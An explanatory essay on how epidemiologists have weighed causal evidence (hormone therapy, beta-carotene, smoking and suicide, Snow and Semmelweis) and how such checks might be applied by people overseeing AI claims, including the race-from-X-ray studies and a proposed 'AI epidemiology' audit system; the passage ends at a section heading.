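In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) cites a 1998 analysis that pooled these studies, in which women who took oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk of other women, and those who took it with a progestin had 0.66 times the risk. The first figure had a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.75, so chance was unlikely to explain it. The benefit was also biologically plausible, because oestrogen tablets lower LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries, and raise HDL cholesterol, which doctors then thought protective.

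The Women's Health Initiative tested the combined treatment in a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women. In 2002, after about five years, its investigators reported that women on hormones developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of women on a placebo (the interval for this hazard ratio was 1.02 to 1.63). For stroke the ratio was 1.41. The effect on cholesterol was real, but hormones also make blood clot more easily, a risk that someone could miss by checking only whether the drug could plausibly help.

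One explanation for the earlier results is *healthy-user bias*. People who take a preventive medicine tend to be richer and to look after themselves better than people who don't, so they would have done better even without it. The effect can be large. A 1980 report from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol drugs in men who had had a heart attack, covered the men who received a placebo. About 15% of those who took most of their pills died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who did not. Since the pills were inert, the difference must have come from differences between the two groups of men.

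Healthy-user bias probably affected the hormone studies too, but it doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015), in *Point*, observe that the same kind of studies got most other outcomes roughly right, including blood clots, stroke, breast cancer and colon cancer, where their results were in line with the trials. If hormone users were so much healthier that a harmful drug appeared to protect their hearts, one would expect a similar distortion for stroke, which has many of the same risk factors.

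Vandenbroucke and Pearce favour an explanation based on when researchers started tracking the women. In the trials, hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, and the risk later fell below that of untreated women. Most of the earlier studies enrolled women who were already taking hormones, and most of these women were past the years of higher risk.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose untreated women have 4 heart attacks per 1,000 each year, and hormones double this to 8 for two years and then lower it to 3. A five-year trial would count 25 heart attacks per 1,000 treated women (8 + 8 + 3 + 3 + 3) and 20 per 1,000 untreated women, a ratio of 1.25. Researchers who enrolled women after two years of treatment would correctly count 3 a year against 4, a ratio of 0.75.

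Two analyses directly support this account. When researchers divided the women in the Women's Health Initiative's separate observational study by how long they had taken hormones, the results for heart disease agreed with the trials. Another team reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials, counting only women who had just started taking hormones, and its results also agreed with the trials. It is less clear why the risk later falls below normal. One suggestion is that the women most prone to a heart attack have already had one, but Vandenbroucke and Pearce doubt that this explains the whole drop.

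### Many studies with the same mistake

Suissa blames several errors in the hormone studies, including *immortal time bias*. He explains it most fully with inhaled steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Several large studies had reported that patients who used the steroids were 30% to 40% less likely to die. In the first, researchers followed patients in Ontario for up to a year after they left hospital, and counted anyone who picked up a steroid prescription within 90 days as a user from the first day. Patients had to be alive to pick up a prescription, so nobody in the user group could have died before then, but the researchers credited the drug with their survival during that time.

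Suissa shows the effect with rounded figures. Take two groups of 12,000 patients, each followed for a total of 9,000 person-years (one person-year is one patient followed for one year), with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. The death rates are 11.1 and 15.6 per 100 person-years, and the ratio is 0.71. If users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, 1,500 of their person-years came before they had taken anything. Moving these to the other side gives

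users: 1,000 / 7,500 = 13.3 per 100

non-users: 1,400 / 10,500 = 13.3 per 100

The ratio becomes 1.00 and the benefit disappears. The 45 days is an assumption, but Suissa's team got the same result from real records of 979 patients in Saskatchewan, where the original method gave a hazard ratio of 0.69 and the corrected one gave 1.00. In 2007, TORCH, a randomised trial of 6,112 patients, also found no reduction in deaths with the steroid itself.

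An overseer who counted studies would have found the steroid claim highly consistent. Hill had asked for agreement between different methods because similar studies can repeat the same error, but even that would not have fully protected the overseer here. The studies used different databases and defined their groups differently, yet several contained some form of immortal time bias. One paper's title described its two designs as free of this bias, but Suissa found it in that study too.

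### What the hormone trial left open

The women in the hormone trial were 63 years old on average, and many had started treatment long after the menopause. A second question about timing is whether the risk depends on a woman's age when she starts the drug, separately from how long she has been taking it. Women who start in their fifties may have healthier arteries and face less risk.

US policy has moved in this direction. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began removing statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from hormone therapy's boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. It approved the changes for the first six products in February 2026. The agency says that, in randomised studies, women who started hormone therapy within ten years of the menopause, generally before 60, had fewer fractures and fewer deaths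 from all causes. RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* reports that the agency also wanted labels to suggest starting in that period when treating moderate to severe symptoms.

Labels for products that contain only oestrogen and act on the whole body will still warn of possible increases in cardiovascular disease and breast cancer, according to The Medical Letter, a bulletin on prescription drugs. The bulletin adds that more long-term safety data on younger women would be useful. Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, has since reported on a long-term study in which women aged 45 to 59 who took hormones had no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death.

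So the 2002 result may have made hormones look more dangerous than they are for the women most likely to want them. But an absence of extra risk is still much less than the 30% protection that the early studies seemed to show. CBS News' *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms* (October 2026) describes a guideline that recommends hormones for symptoms such as hot flushes, their original use.

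### Beta-carotene for smokers

Beta-carotene is the orange pigment in carrots, and the body turns it into vitamin A. By the early 1980s, researchers had repeatedly found less lung cancer among people who ate more of it or had more of it in their blood. There was often a gradient, with risk falling as intake or blood levels rose. A protective effect also made biological sense, since beta-carotene can neutralise reactive molecules that damage DNA, and vitamin A helps to control how cells develop. Peto, Doll and colleagues (1981) reviewed the evidence in *Can Dietary Beta-Carotene Materially Reduce Human Cancer Rates?* and thought it worth testing in trials.

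The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta Carotene Cancer Prevention Study (ATBC) enrolled 29,133 male smokers in Finland. Half of them took 20 milligrams of beta-carotene a day for five to eight years. In 1994 the investigators reported 474 new lung cancers among the men who took beta-carotene and 402 among those who did not, an increase of 18%. Deaths from all causes were 8% higher in the beta-carotene group.

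A second trial, the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), enrolled 18,314 smokers, former smokers and men who had worked with asbestos. Participants received either 30 milligrams of beta-carotene together with vitamin A, or a placebo. Investigators stopped the trial 21 months early, in January 1996. Those who took the supplements had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths than those on the placebo. Of the two trials, only ATBC can separate the effect of beta-carotene from that of vitamin A, because ATBC didn't give anyone vitamin A.

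The old association between beta-carotene and less lung cancer appeared even in the population in which the pills did harm. Holick, Michaud and colleagues (2002) found that the Finnish men with the most beta-carotene in their blood at the start had about a fifth less lung cancer than those with the least. People with high levels tend to eat more fruit and vegetables and to smoke less heavily, and either could explain their lower risk. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked helps only as far as people report their smoking accurately.

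The supplements raised the men's blood levels of beta-carotene more than tenfold, far beyond what a normal diet could do, so the trials do not strictly show that the beta-carotene in a carrot is useless. They do show that it was a mistake to infer from the gradient that more would be better, because a gradient supports a claim only over the doses that people in the data had.

Biologists had a credible mechanism for protection before the trials, and afterwards they found one for harm. In 1999, Xiang-Dong Wang and colleagues reported that ferrets given high doses of beta-carotene and exposed to tobacco smoke developed lung changes of the kind that can precede cancer. If biologists can find a mechanism for either result, finding one does little to help predict which result to expect.

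Vitamin E supplements are a similar case. Two studies from 1993 linked them to less heart disease, but a later review of trials found no benefit, as Davey Smith describes in *Triangulation and Mendelian randomization*. *Correlation without a cause (2020)* counts this among epidemiology's "consequential" failures and criticizes the profession for tending not to discuss such cases.

### Smoking, suicide and murder

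Smokers are more likely than non-smokers to kill themselves, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes. *Smoking and suicide among nurses* covers more than 100,000 nurses from 1976 to 1988. Those who smoked 1 to 24 cigarettes a day had twice the risk of those who had never smoked, and those who smoked 25 or more had four times the risk. In *Cigarettes and Suicide*, Miller, Hemenway and Rimm (2000) found that among 50,000 male health professionals, light smokers had 2.6 times the risk, but this figure was very uncertain because there were only 82 suicides in the whole group.

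*Examining the effect of smoking on suicidal ideation and attempts* (Harrison, Munafò and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways smoking could lead to suicide. For example, there is evidence that smoking lowers serotonin, a brain chemical linked to mood and impulsiveness, and smoking also causes painful illnesses. The claim that smoking leads to suicide therefore passes the checks for consistency, dose-response and mechanism.

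In 1992 George Davey Smith, Andrew Phillips and James Neaton tested whether smokers were also more likely to be murdered, which is the same kind of test as looking for head lice in drinkers. *Causal inference with observational data* reports that smoking was as strongly associated with being murdered as with suicide. Smoking does not plausibly make other people commit murder, so something else about smokers' lives, such as poverty, alcohol or a taste for risk, must explain that association. It could explain the association with suicide as well.

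The bound on confounders from the lung cancer debate shows why the suicide claim was much more vulnerable. A hidden factor had to account for a ratio of 4 for suicide among the heaviest-smoking nurses, compared with 32 for lung cancer among the doctors. Suppose that some factor, such as a drinking problem, multiplies the risk of suicide by ten and that 5% of non-smokers have it. If smoking had no effect, 21% of the lighter smokers and 53% of the heavy smokers would need to have the factor to produce the nurses' figures. The 53% is high for any single factor, but several factors together could produce the same result. The study of doctors that found the lung cancer gradient also found an association between smoking and suicide, and *Mortality in relation to smoking*, a report on its first 40 years, says this was "perhaps" due to personality and alcohol.

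Smoking may still affect suicide risk, and some researchers think it does. *Prospective association between tobacco smoking and death by suicide* (Evins, Korhonen and colleagues, 2017) followed Finnish twins for 35 years. Heavy smokers had 3.5 times the suicide risk of people who had never smoked, and lighter smokers 2.3 times. The link remained after adjustment for alcohol and depressive symptoms. In pairs where only one twin smoked and only one died by suicide, the smoker was six times as likely to be the one who died, though there were so few such pairs that the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 24. Comparing twins largely controls for upbringing and partly for genes, but not for whatever made one twin smoke and the other not.

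Harrison and colleagues used genes in another way, called *Mendelian randomisation*. Some genetic variants make people slightly more likely to smoke or to smoke heavily. People inherit these variants at conception, so later unhappiness or drinking can't change which ones they have, and the variants work a little like random assignment. In ordinary comparisons, people who had ever smoked had about twice the odds of having attempted suicide. The genetic comparisons gave no clear evidence that smoking affects suicide attempts. Variants linked to starting smoking were associated with more attempts, but over half of them predicted suicide attempts better than they predicted smoking, which suggests that the causation may run the other way.

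The genetic result is weaker than it may sound. The score for lifetime smoking explained less than 0.2% of the differences in how much people smoked, and the interval around its estimated effect on suicide attempts only just included zero, so whether smoking causes suicide remains an open question. For an overseer, the result on murder matters more than the answer to that question. If a causal claim that is almost certainly false has the same gradient as the one under review, the gradient has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for claims of that kind, which means it barely helps separate true ones from false ones and should hardly change anyone's mind.

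### True claims that doctors rejected

The same habits of mind that led doctors to accept Farr's law led them to reject Snow's theory of cholera. Snow argued that the disease spread when people swallowed traces of earlier victims' diarrhoea, usually in water. He was right, and his best-known comparison found a 14-fold difference in deaths between customers of two water companies. His colleagues thought his work ingenious but seriously flawed.

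They had reasons for their doubts. Eyler quotes Edmund Parkes, a doctor who had reviewed Snow's book and later explained his own. During the 1832 epidemic, men had tasted and even drunk the discharges of cholera patients without harm, and washerwomen who handled patients' clothes did not fall ill especially often. These observations seemed to be direct evidence against Snow's claim. But many people who swallow cholera bacteria never become ill, so the observations could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong.

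Some criticism of Snow's data was also fair. Two water companies competed house by house in parts of South London, which should have produced a nearly ideal natural experiment, since neighbours differed only in their water. But Snow did not know how many homes each company supplied in those districts. His ratio compared all the customers of both companies across their whole areas, which also differed in elevation, income and housing. Parkes also remarked about the Broad Street pump that London had so many wells that any outbreak would probably have one near its centre.

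Doctors objected most to Snow's insistence that people caught cholera only by swallowing its poison. They believed that epidemics had several causes acting together, and an official committee fitted his evidence into that view by concluding that the poison could develop in either foul air or foul water. Eyler thinks that, by the standards of the time, Snow was more dogmatic and less open-minded than Farr, which is a useful correction to the usual story. Careful people applying a sensible standard preferred the wrong theory, and Bingham and colleagues say that hundreds more people in Britain died as a result.

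Ignaz Semmelweis had a similar experience at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and one by midwives. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and about 4% in the midwives' clinic. Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands after dissections, and in May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate in the doctors' clinic was about 1.3%, the same as in the midwives' clinic.

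Semmelweis's evidence was strong by Hill's standards, with a large difference between similar groups and an experiment that removed the suspected cause. But many leading obstetricians did not accept it. Like Snow, he insisted on a single cause for a disease that most doctors attributed to many, and nobody could yet identify what on the hands caused it. He also made things worse by not publishing a full account until 1861. The typhus passenger whom Hill's essayist would have found absurd also had a correct suspicion with no accepted biology behind it.

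True claims that were rejected as implausible are probably undercounted. Researchers tend to leave such claims alone, so nobody learns that they were true unless a stubborn person pursues them or the theory changes. Snow and Semmelweis are famous because later biologists vindicated them. A false claim that looks plausible is more likely to be discovered, because someone may pay for a trial, which has a good chance of exposing it.

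### How often do the checks get it right?

Swaen and van Amelsvoort (2009), in *A Weight of Evidence Approach to Causal Inference*, came closest to scoring Hill's list. They took 159 agents that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified as carcinogenic to humans (group 1) or probably carcinogenic to humans (group 2A). They judged each agent on all nine viewpoints, then used a statistical method to find the weights that best separated the two groups. Strength, consistency and experiment carried the most weight. The weighted scores matched the agency's classification for 130 of the 159 agents (82%).

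Treating this 82% as an accuracy rate is partly circular, because the agency's classes are also expert judgements. BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC* explains that evidence in humans counts as "sufficient" when the experts consider a causal association established and can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. They use much the same list to decide that. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* describes Hill's factors as useful guidance for this purpose and reproducible findings as one of the strongest arguments for a cause. Swaen and van Amelsvoort therefore measured how well one application of Hill's ideas reproduces another. If the agency had wrongly put an agent in group 1 because the studies shared a bias, a score that repeated the mistake would count as correct.

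The 82% also needs a baseline. Putting every agent in the larger class, without looking at the evidence, would be right as often as that class occurs. If 95 of the 159 agents were in group 1, this would get 60% right, and using Hill's viewpoints would remove 35 of the 64 errors. If 120 were in group 1, it would get 75% right, and the viewpoints would remove only 10 of the 39 errors. Accuracy would probably also be lower than 82% on new agents, because Swaen and van Amelsvoort fitted the weights to the same agents that they then classified.

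A bigger problem for calculating a likelihood ratio is that the study included no harmless substances. The agency considers the agents in both classes at least probably carcinogenic. The study therefore cannot show how often a harmless substance would pass, and this rate of false acceptance is half of what an overseer needs to know.

Holman, Arnold-Reed and colleagues (2001), in *A Psychometric Experiment in Causal Inference*, asked 159 epidemiologists in Australia and New Zealand to judge invented summaries of evidence about a chemical and a disease. Each person read 12 summaries and decided whether the chemical was a cause. The researchers varied features of the summaries to estimate how much each affected the decisions.

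Statistical significance and the absence of a known confounder had some of the largest effects on the epidemiologists' judgments, followed by the strength of the association. Extra supporting studies stopped making a difference after about a dozen. The epidemiologists also tended to discount results that just missed the usual threshold for significance, although the strength of evidence barely changes at that threshold. Hill had complained that significance tests distract people from worse problems. Because the chemicals and diseases were imaginary, there was no true answer, so the experiment cannot show whether weighing evidence this way leads to correct conclusions.

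### Comparing observational studies with trials

Randomised trials give a more independent standard because random assignment deals with confounders, even those nobody has thought of. The results depend heavily on which claims people choose to compare.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined highly cited studies that had reported a treatment worked. Later research contradicted the results or found smaller effects for five of the six non-randomised studies, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Young and Karr (2011), in *Deming, Data and Observational Studies*, collected 52 claims from observational studies, many about vitamins, that researchers later tested in 12 trials. The trials confirmed none of the claims, and for five they found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

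Zero out of 52 is worse than one might expect, even if few of the claims were likely to be true. Suppose that only 5% of proposed vitamin benefits are real and that each claim had passed two independent checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds that a claim was true would rise from 1:19 to 9:19, so about a third of the claims, or 17 of the 52, should have been true. Real benefits may be rarer than 5%, or the checks may have been weaker than assumed or made the same errors. Some trials may also have been too small or too short to detect a modest benefit. Young and Karr chose their examples to make a point, and several claims came from the same trial, so nobody should treat zero as a general success rate.

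Observational studies agree much more closely with randomised trials in broader comparisons. A Cochrane review by Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier comparisons across many medical subjects and found that the two kinds of study differed on average by only about 8% in their estimates of relative effect. But such an average can hide serious errors. If observational studies exaggerate one treatment's benefit by half and understate another's to the same degree, the average difference is zero, yet patients get bad advice about both treatments.

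In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials, matching each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as they could. They then compared each result with that of the original trial. The results had a correlation of 0.82, and in 75% of cases they agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect and in which direction. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed them to imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

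This fits the hormone case, where researchers got the trial's answer from observational data once they counted from the start of treatment. It suggests that many failures come from design errors that people can find and fix. But Wang and colleagues had a trial to imitate, so they knew what question to ask and which patients to include. An overseer with a new claim has no such guide. These comparisons also didn't record which of Hill's viewpoints each claim had satisfied beforehand, so they measure the reliability of whole studies but not the likelihood ratio of each check.

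## Can the epidemiological checks be carried over to AI claims?

An overseer can run the same case through an AI model twice, changing only one thing, which an epidemiologist cannot do with a person. In the drug example, the overseer could enter a patient's record once with lansoprazole and once without it, then compare the two answers.

This makes some of the checks easier to carry out than they were in medicine, but mostly as tests of the model. If the model's risk score goes up with the dose of lansoprazole in the record, the overseer learns that the model responds to the dose, but not whether patients do. The model could have picked up the gradient from records in which sicker people took more of the drug.

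### Four things an overseer can try

In a dose-response test, the overseer changes one input gradually and checks whether the output changes in proportion. For the drug pair, the overseer could vary the dose, but it may be more useful to hold the drugs constant and vary a suspected confounder, such as the number of earlier stays in intensive care. If the score rises with those stays but barely changes with the dose, the system is mainly detecting how ill people are.

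Some inputs should make no difference, so the overseer hopes the model's predictions stay the same when those inputs change. In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers simulated chest X-rays taken with less radiation and measured how far a model's predictions moved. When they split the images by the direction of the X-ray beam, the average shifts were between 0.002 and 0.015, although nine comparisons showed a statistically significant change in performance. A weakness of all such tests is that the altered case may be one that could never occur. For example, a model might give a strange answer for a record with 20 times the normal dose, and that answer would have no bearing on real patients.

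To check consistency, the overseer can repeat the analysis on data from somewhere else or put the question to an unrelated model. New data can expose a system that has learned a quirk of the old data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* mentions models that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays by learning where each image had been taken. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a model can predict the disease fairly well by recognising the hospital, but this method fails at a third hospital. An unrelated model can expose errors specific to the first model, but it is less help with errors that both learned from similar data.

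A coherence check compares the claim with guidelines, textbooks or rules, and it catches gross errors with little effort. In Tempest-Walters's chess example, GPT-2, an early language model, recommends that White move a pawn when White has no pawns. The check cannot catch an error that agrees with the textbook, and it will count against a true discovery if the textbook says otherwise.

The overseer can also add *negative controls*, cases where the right answer is "no effect". Murder was the negative control for smoking and suicide. For the drug pair, the overseer could ask the system about 100 other pairs that are known to be harmless together. Suppose the system calls 30 of them dangerous, along with 90 of 100 pairs that are known to be dangerous. Its warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 90/30 = 3. If it wrongly flagged only 3 of the harmless pairs, the ratio would be 30. For a pair with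 a 1% prior chance of being dangerous, a warning would raise that chance to about 3% with the first ratio and about 23% with the second.

This makes negative controls especially valuable, because they measure how often false claims pass, which the studies of Hill's list never did. But the measurement holds only for claims that resemble the controls. Pairs that everyone knows to be harmless are probably easier than obscure ones, since the system may have learned from the medical literature that they are harmless. So even a perfect score on the controls would not make this a bounded check.

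### Models that infer race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally believed that nobody can tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition models to do it, using patients' self-reported race. Three of their nine datasets contained a total of about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients, and the others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The study included only Asian, Black and White patients because the datasets had too few people from most other groups.

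Each result is an *AUC*, here the probability that a model gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On chest X-rays, the models reached 0.98 or 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two datasets. The AUC was 0.96 on CT scans, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere, and 0.81 on mammograms.

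A coherence check would have counted against the claim that the models could predict a patient's race from an image, even though the claim was true. Researchers could verify it without such a check by comparing each prediction with the patient's recorded race. What the models were responding to remained unclear. Epidemiological methods suit that question well because it is causal, with features of the image as possible causes and the model's output as the effect.

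Gichoya and colleagues listed rival explanations for how the models predicted race and worked out what each would imply. The models might have recognised body build, diseases that are more common in one group, or denser bones. If they relied on body build, body-mass index (BMI) alone should predict race about as well as the images do. If they relied on bone density, hiding the bones should ruin the predictions.

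| What the model had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-rays | 0.98 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.96 |
| X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.95 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| BMI alone | 0.55 |
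| Average pixel values alone | 0.50 |

The rows come from different datasets and models, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 0.65 and 0.98 is large. The models also did well among patients of similar BMI, and when trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment.

Two results fit less well. A model trained on data in which the groups had equal rates of disease reached an AUC of only 0.75, a drop that Gichoya and colleagues list but do not discuss in the article itself. Equalising the groups may have left too few images to learn from, or disease may matter more than the labels suggest. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays, by Jabbour and colleagues, reported an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the way that model was trained, but could not obtain the data to check.

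The study had no strict negative control. The closest test, in the last row of the table, gave the models only average pixel values, and they did no better than guessing. This is some reassurance that the procedure does not produce a high AUC regardless of the input. A stricter control would have trained the same models to predict something an X-ray cannot contain, such as whether the patient's record number is odd. An AUC well above 0.5 would then have pointed to a flaw in the experiment.

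### Taking the images apart

The researchers also degraded the images in stages. The AUC stayed above 0.95 as long as images were at least 160 by 160 pixels. It fell at lower resolutions, but the models still did better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the models could recognise race until the images were badly blurred. When they filtered out the broad shapes and kept the fine detail, the models still recognised race in images that the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays.

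Accuracy would fall under any explanation once enough of the image was removed, so a gradient alone hardly helps to choose between explanations. The point at which accuracy falls is more useful. If race showed only in fine texture, shrinking the images should have hidden it early, and if it showed only in the shape of the body, removing the broad shapes should have hidden it early. Neither happened, so the information seems to be present at both scales.

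According to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the team trained new models on the degraded images for the resolution and filtering tests, so those results show how much information about race was left. For noise and blur, it degraded only the test images. A model that wasn't trained on blurred X-rays may do badly on them even if the information is still there, so the table's low figures for noise and blur are harder to interpret.

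Banerjee and colleagues also divided each image into a grid of nine squares. This time they measured the AUC for distinguishing White patients from all others. It was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. Models given only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row and 0.60 with the bottom centre square. These results count against the idea that the models relied on a marker in one corner of the film.

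The team described one of their tests as a search for a dose-response effect. Black patients in the United States have worse health on average, and the effects of discrimination and stress might accumulate in the body over a lifetime. If the models were picking up that damage, they should have recognised race more easily in older patients, but they recognised it about equally well at all ages. As with oestrogen and endometrial cancer, looking for a gradient was useful because a particular rival explanation predicted one.

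Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features responsible. They state in their abstract that the ability is not due to proxies for race, but in their discussion they allow that many features in combination could be partly responsible. The evidence supports the more cautious statement, because they showed that the confounders they measured could not account for the result but did not rule out unmeasured ones.

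### A suspect with a name

Later researchers named a candidate, as Hill had wanted his critics to do. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings used to take and process the X-rays affect the predictions of race, and that correcting for them makes diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved patients. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) includes the direction of the X-ray beam among the possible cues. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. If this happens more often to patients of one race, the beam's direction carries information about race.

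Gichoya and colleagues had considered a similar possibility. They argued that in two of their datasets all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption now looks like the weak point, because two patients in the same hospital can still get different kinds of X-ray. Testing the models on other hospitals' images would not have revealed the problem if those hospitals chose between kinds of X-ray in similar ways. This is the constant error Hill described, and the agreement between datasets made the result look better understood than it was.

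It is still unclear how much of the ability this explains. *RadDiff* (2026), which introduces a system for describing differences between two sets of medical images, concludes that non-biological confounders are largely responsible. But it compared White with Asian patients, using images that a classifier had already sorted with high confidence. Such a comparison can show which features correlate with the classifier's decisions without showing that the classifier uses them.

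Ultrasound videos of the heart provide a contrast. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well, and the researchers traced them to known confounders. Repeating the test on new data, as Hill would have wanted, showed that only the age and sex predictions held up. On the other hand, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for predicting race from mammograms, well above the 0.81 in the original study. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so X-ray machines cannot fully explain how race gets into medical data.

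A model built to detect disease may use race without anyone noticing. Banerjee and colleagues took such a model, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict race. It scored 0.86 for Black patients, so the disease model had already been extracting features that reveal race. That does not prove it used race in its diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen make the same distinction, and they found that cropping the images to the lungs can reduce a model's reliance on race while keeping its diagnoses about as accurate. An overseer can therefore reduce the problem before anyone has fully explained it, much as the nickel refinery removed its hazard before anyone had identified the substance responsible.

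### Tempest-Walters's "AI epidemiology"

The X-ray researchers spent a great deal of effort on one result. Tempest-Walters wants something that institutions can run all the time, on every answer an AI system gives to an expert. (Other researchers use similar names for different projects. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies AI as an influence on people's health, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts disease surveillance to track harmful AI incidents. Neither is a way to vet a single claim.)

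In the December 2025 version, software records each exchange in a fixed set of fields, including the task, the AI system's conclusion and its justification. A language model with access to professional guidelines then rates how serious an error would be, how well the answer follows the guidelines, and how accurate its facts are. Other fields record whether the expert overrode the answer, what the expert replaced it with, and what eventually happened. After enough cases, the software can warn that experts overrode most similar earlier answers. In the chess example, the warning rests on 165 similar cases and a figure of 85%, both of which Tempest-Walters made up for illustration.

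The ratings for alignment and accuracy are coherence checks. The warnings are closer to surveillance, since they predict errors from the record of similar answers. No field requires anyone to vary the input, repeat the analysis on new data, or add cases where the right answer is "no effect".

The evidence for the proposal was very thin at first. In a pilot with three eye cases, one specialist judged the software's entries and agreed with 17 of 18 items. That result would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 73% even if the items were independent, which they were not, since they came from only three cases. The specialist also overrode one of the AI system's answers that the software had rated high on both alignment and accuracy. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it is the kind of case the ratings are supposed to catch. Another reason to want independent tests is that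 the author's address is at a compliance firm, and part of the proposal's appeal is an audit trail for regulators.

The pilot reported an intraclass correlation of 0.89. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between cases rather than disagreement between raters. But 0.89 is 8 divided by 9, the share of scores on which the specialist and the software agreed. The two measures can differ widely, as a later test by Tempest-Walters shows. A language model rated the seriousness of errors in 57 treatment plans twice and gave the same rating 88% of the time, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.16. Nearly all the plans (52 of 57) fell in the most serious category, so a rater could give the same rating twice most of the time without distinguishing between the plans.

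That later test comes from a revised and considerably more careful version of the proposal. It used 19 invented rheumatology cases, each with three treatment plans: one from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. The rating model gave each plan one score for agreement with the relevant European guideline and another for support in the evidence that the guideline cites. It also scored longer and shorter versions of the AI plans with the same medical content. This amounts to a negative control, since length should have no effect. The longer versions scored the same or slightly lower.

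| Author of the plan | Rated high for agreement with the guideline | Rated high for support in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist board | 68% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 37% |

Suppose, very crudely, that the board's plans were all good and GPT-3.5's were all bad. A high rating for agreement with the guideline would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, and a high rating for evidence only about 1.1. Some of GPT-3.5's plans were surely fine, so the true ratios could be higher, and Tempest-Walters warns against using the figures to rank the authors. He attributes the board's poor ratings for evidence to its brief justifications and to reasoning that the guideline does not contain. That seems plausible, and it shows that a coherence check of this kind rewards an answer for matching the document and gives specialists no credit for knowing more than the document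 contains.

### Can an override count as an outcome?

Doll and Hill counted deaths, whereas Tempest-Walters originally treated experts' overrides as a main outcome alongside real-world consequences. He recognised the danger that experts' shared mistakes would become the standard of truth. For example, in London in 1849, such a system would have recorded doctors overriding Snow's claim about cholera. Tempest-Walters would let outcomes prevail over expert opinion once there are enough of them, but he doesn't say how many are enough.

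An expert may also accept an answer without having judged it correct. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To overrule the tool, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the tool was right. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) argues that under time pressure human review often shrinks to a quick approval. A low override rate could therefore reflect good answers or experts who are too busy to check them.

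The ratings can affect the overrides too. Suppose the ratings are worthless because the software assigns them at random. Experts would normally override 10% of answers, but when they see a low rating they look harder and override 40%. They will then override low-rated answers four times as often as the others, so the ratings will seem to predict overrides well. The revised version therefore makes later outcomes the main test of the ratings.

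Under the revised procedure, the software still invites the expert to consider an override only when a rating is medium or low, which could also hide errors. The eye specialist's one override concerned an answer with high ratings, so the software would not have prompted it, though the expert must still confirm every answer before exporting it. An institution could address this by sending a random sample of highly rated answers for full review, which would also let it estimate how often bad answers pass.

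### Where the comparison with tobacco breaks down

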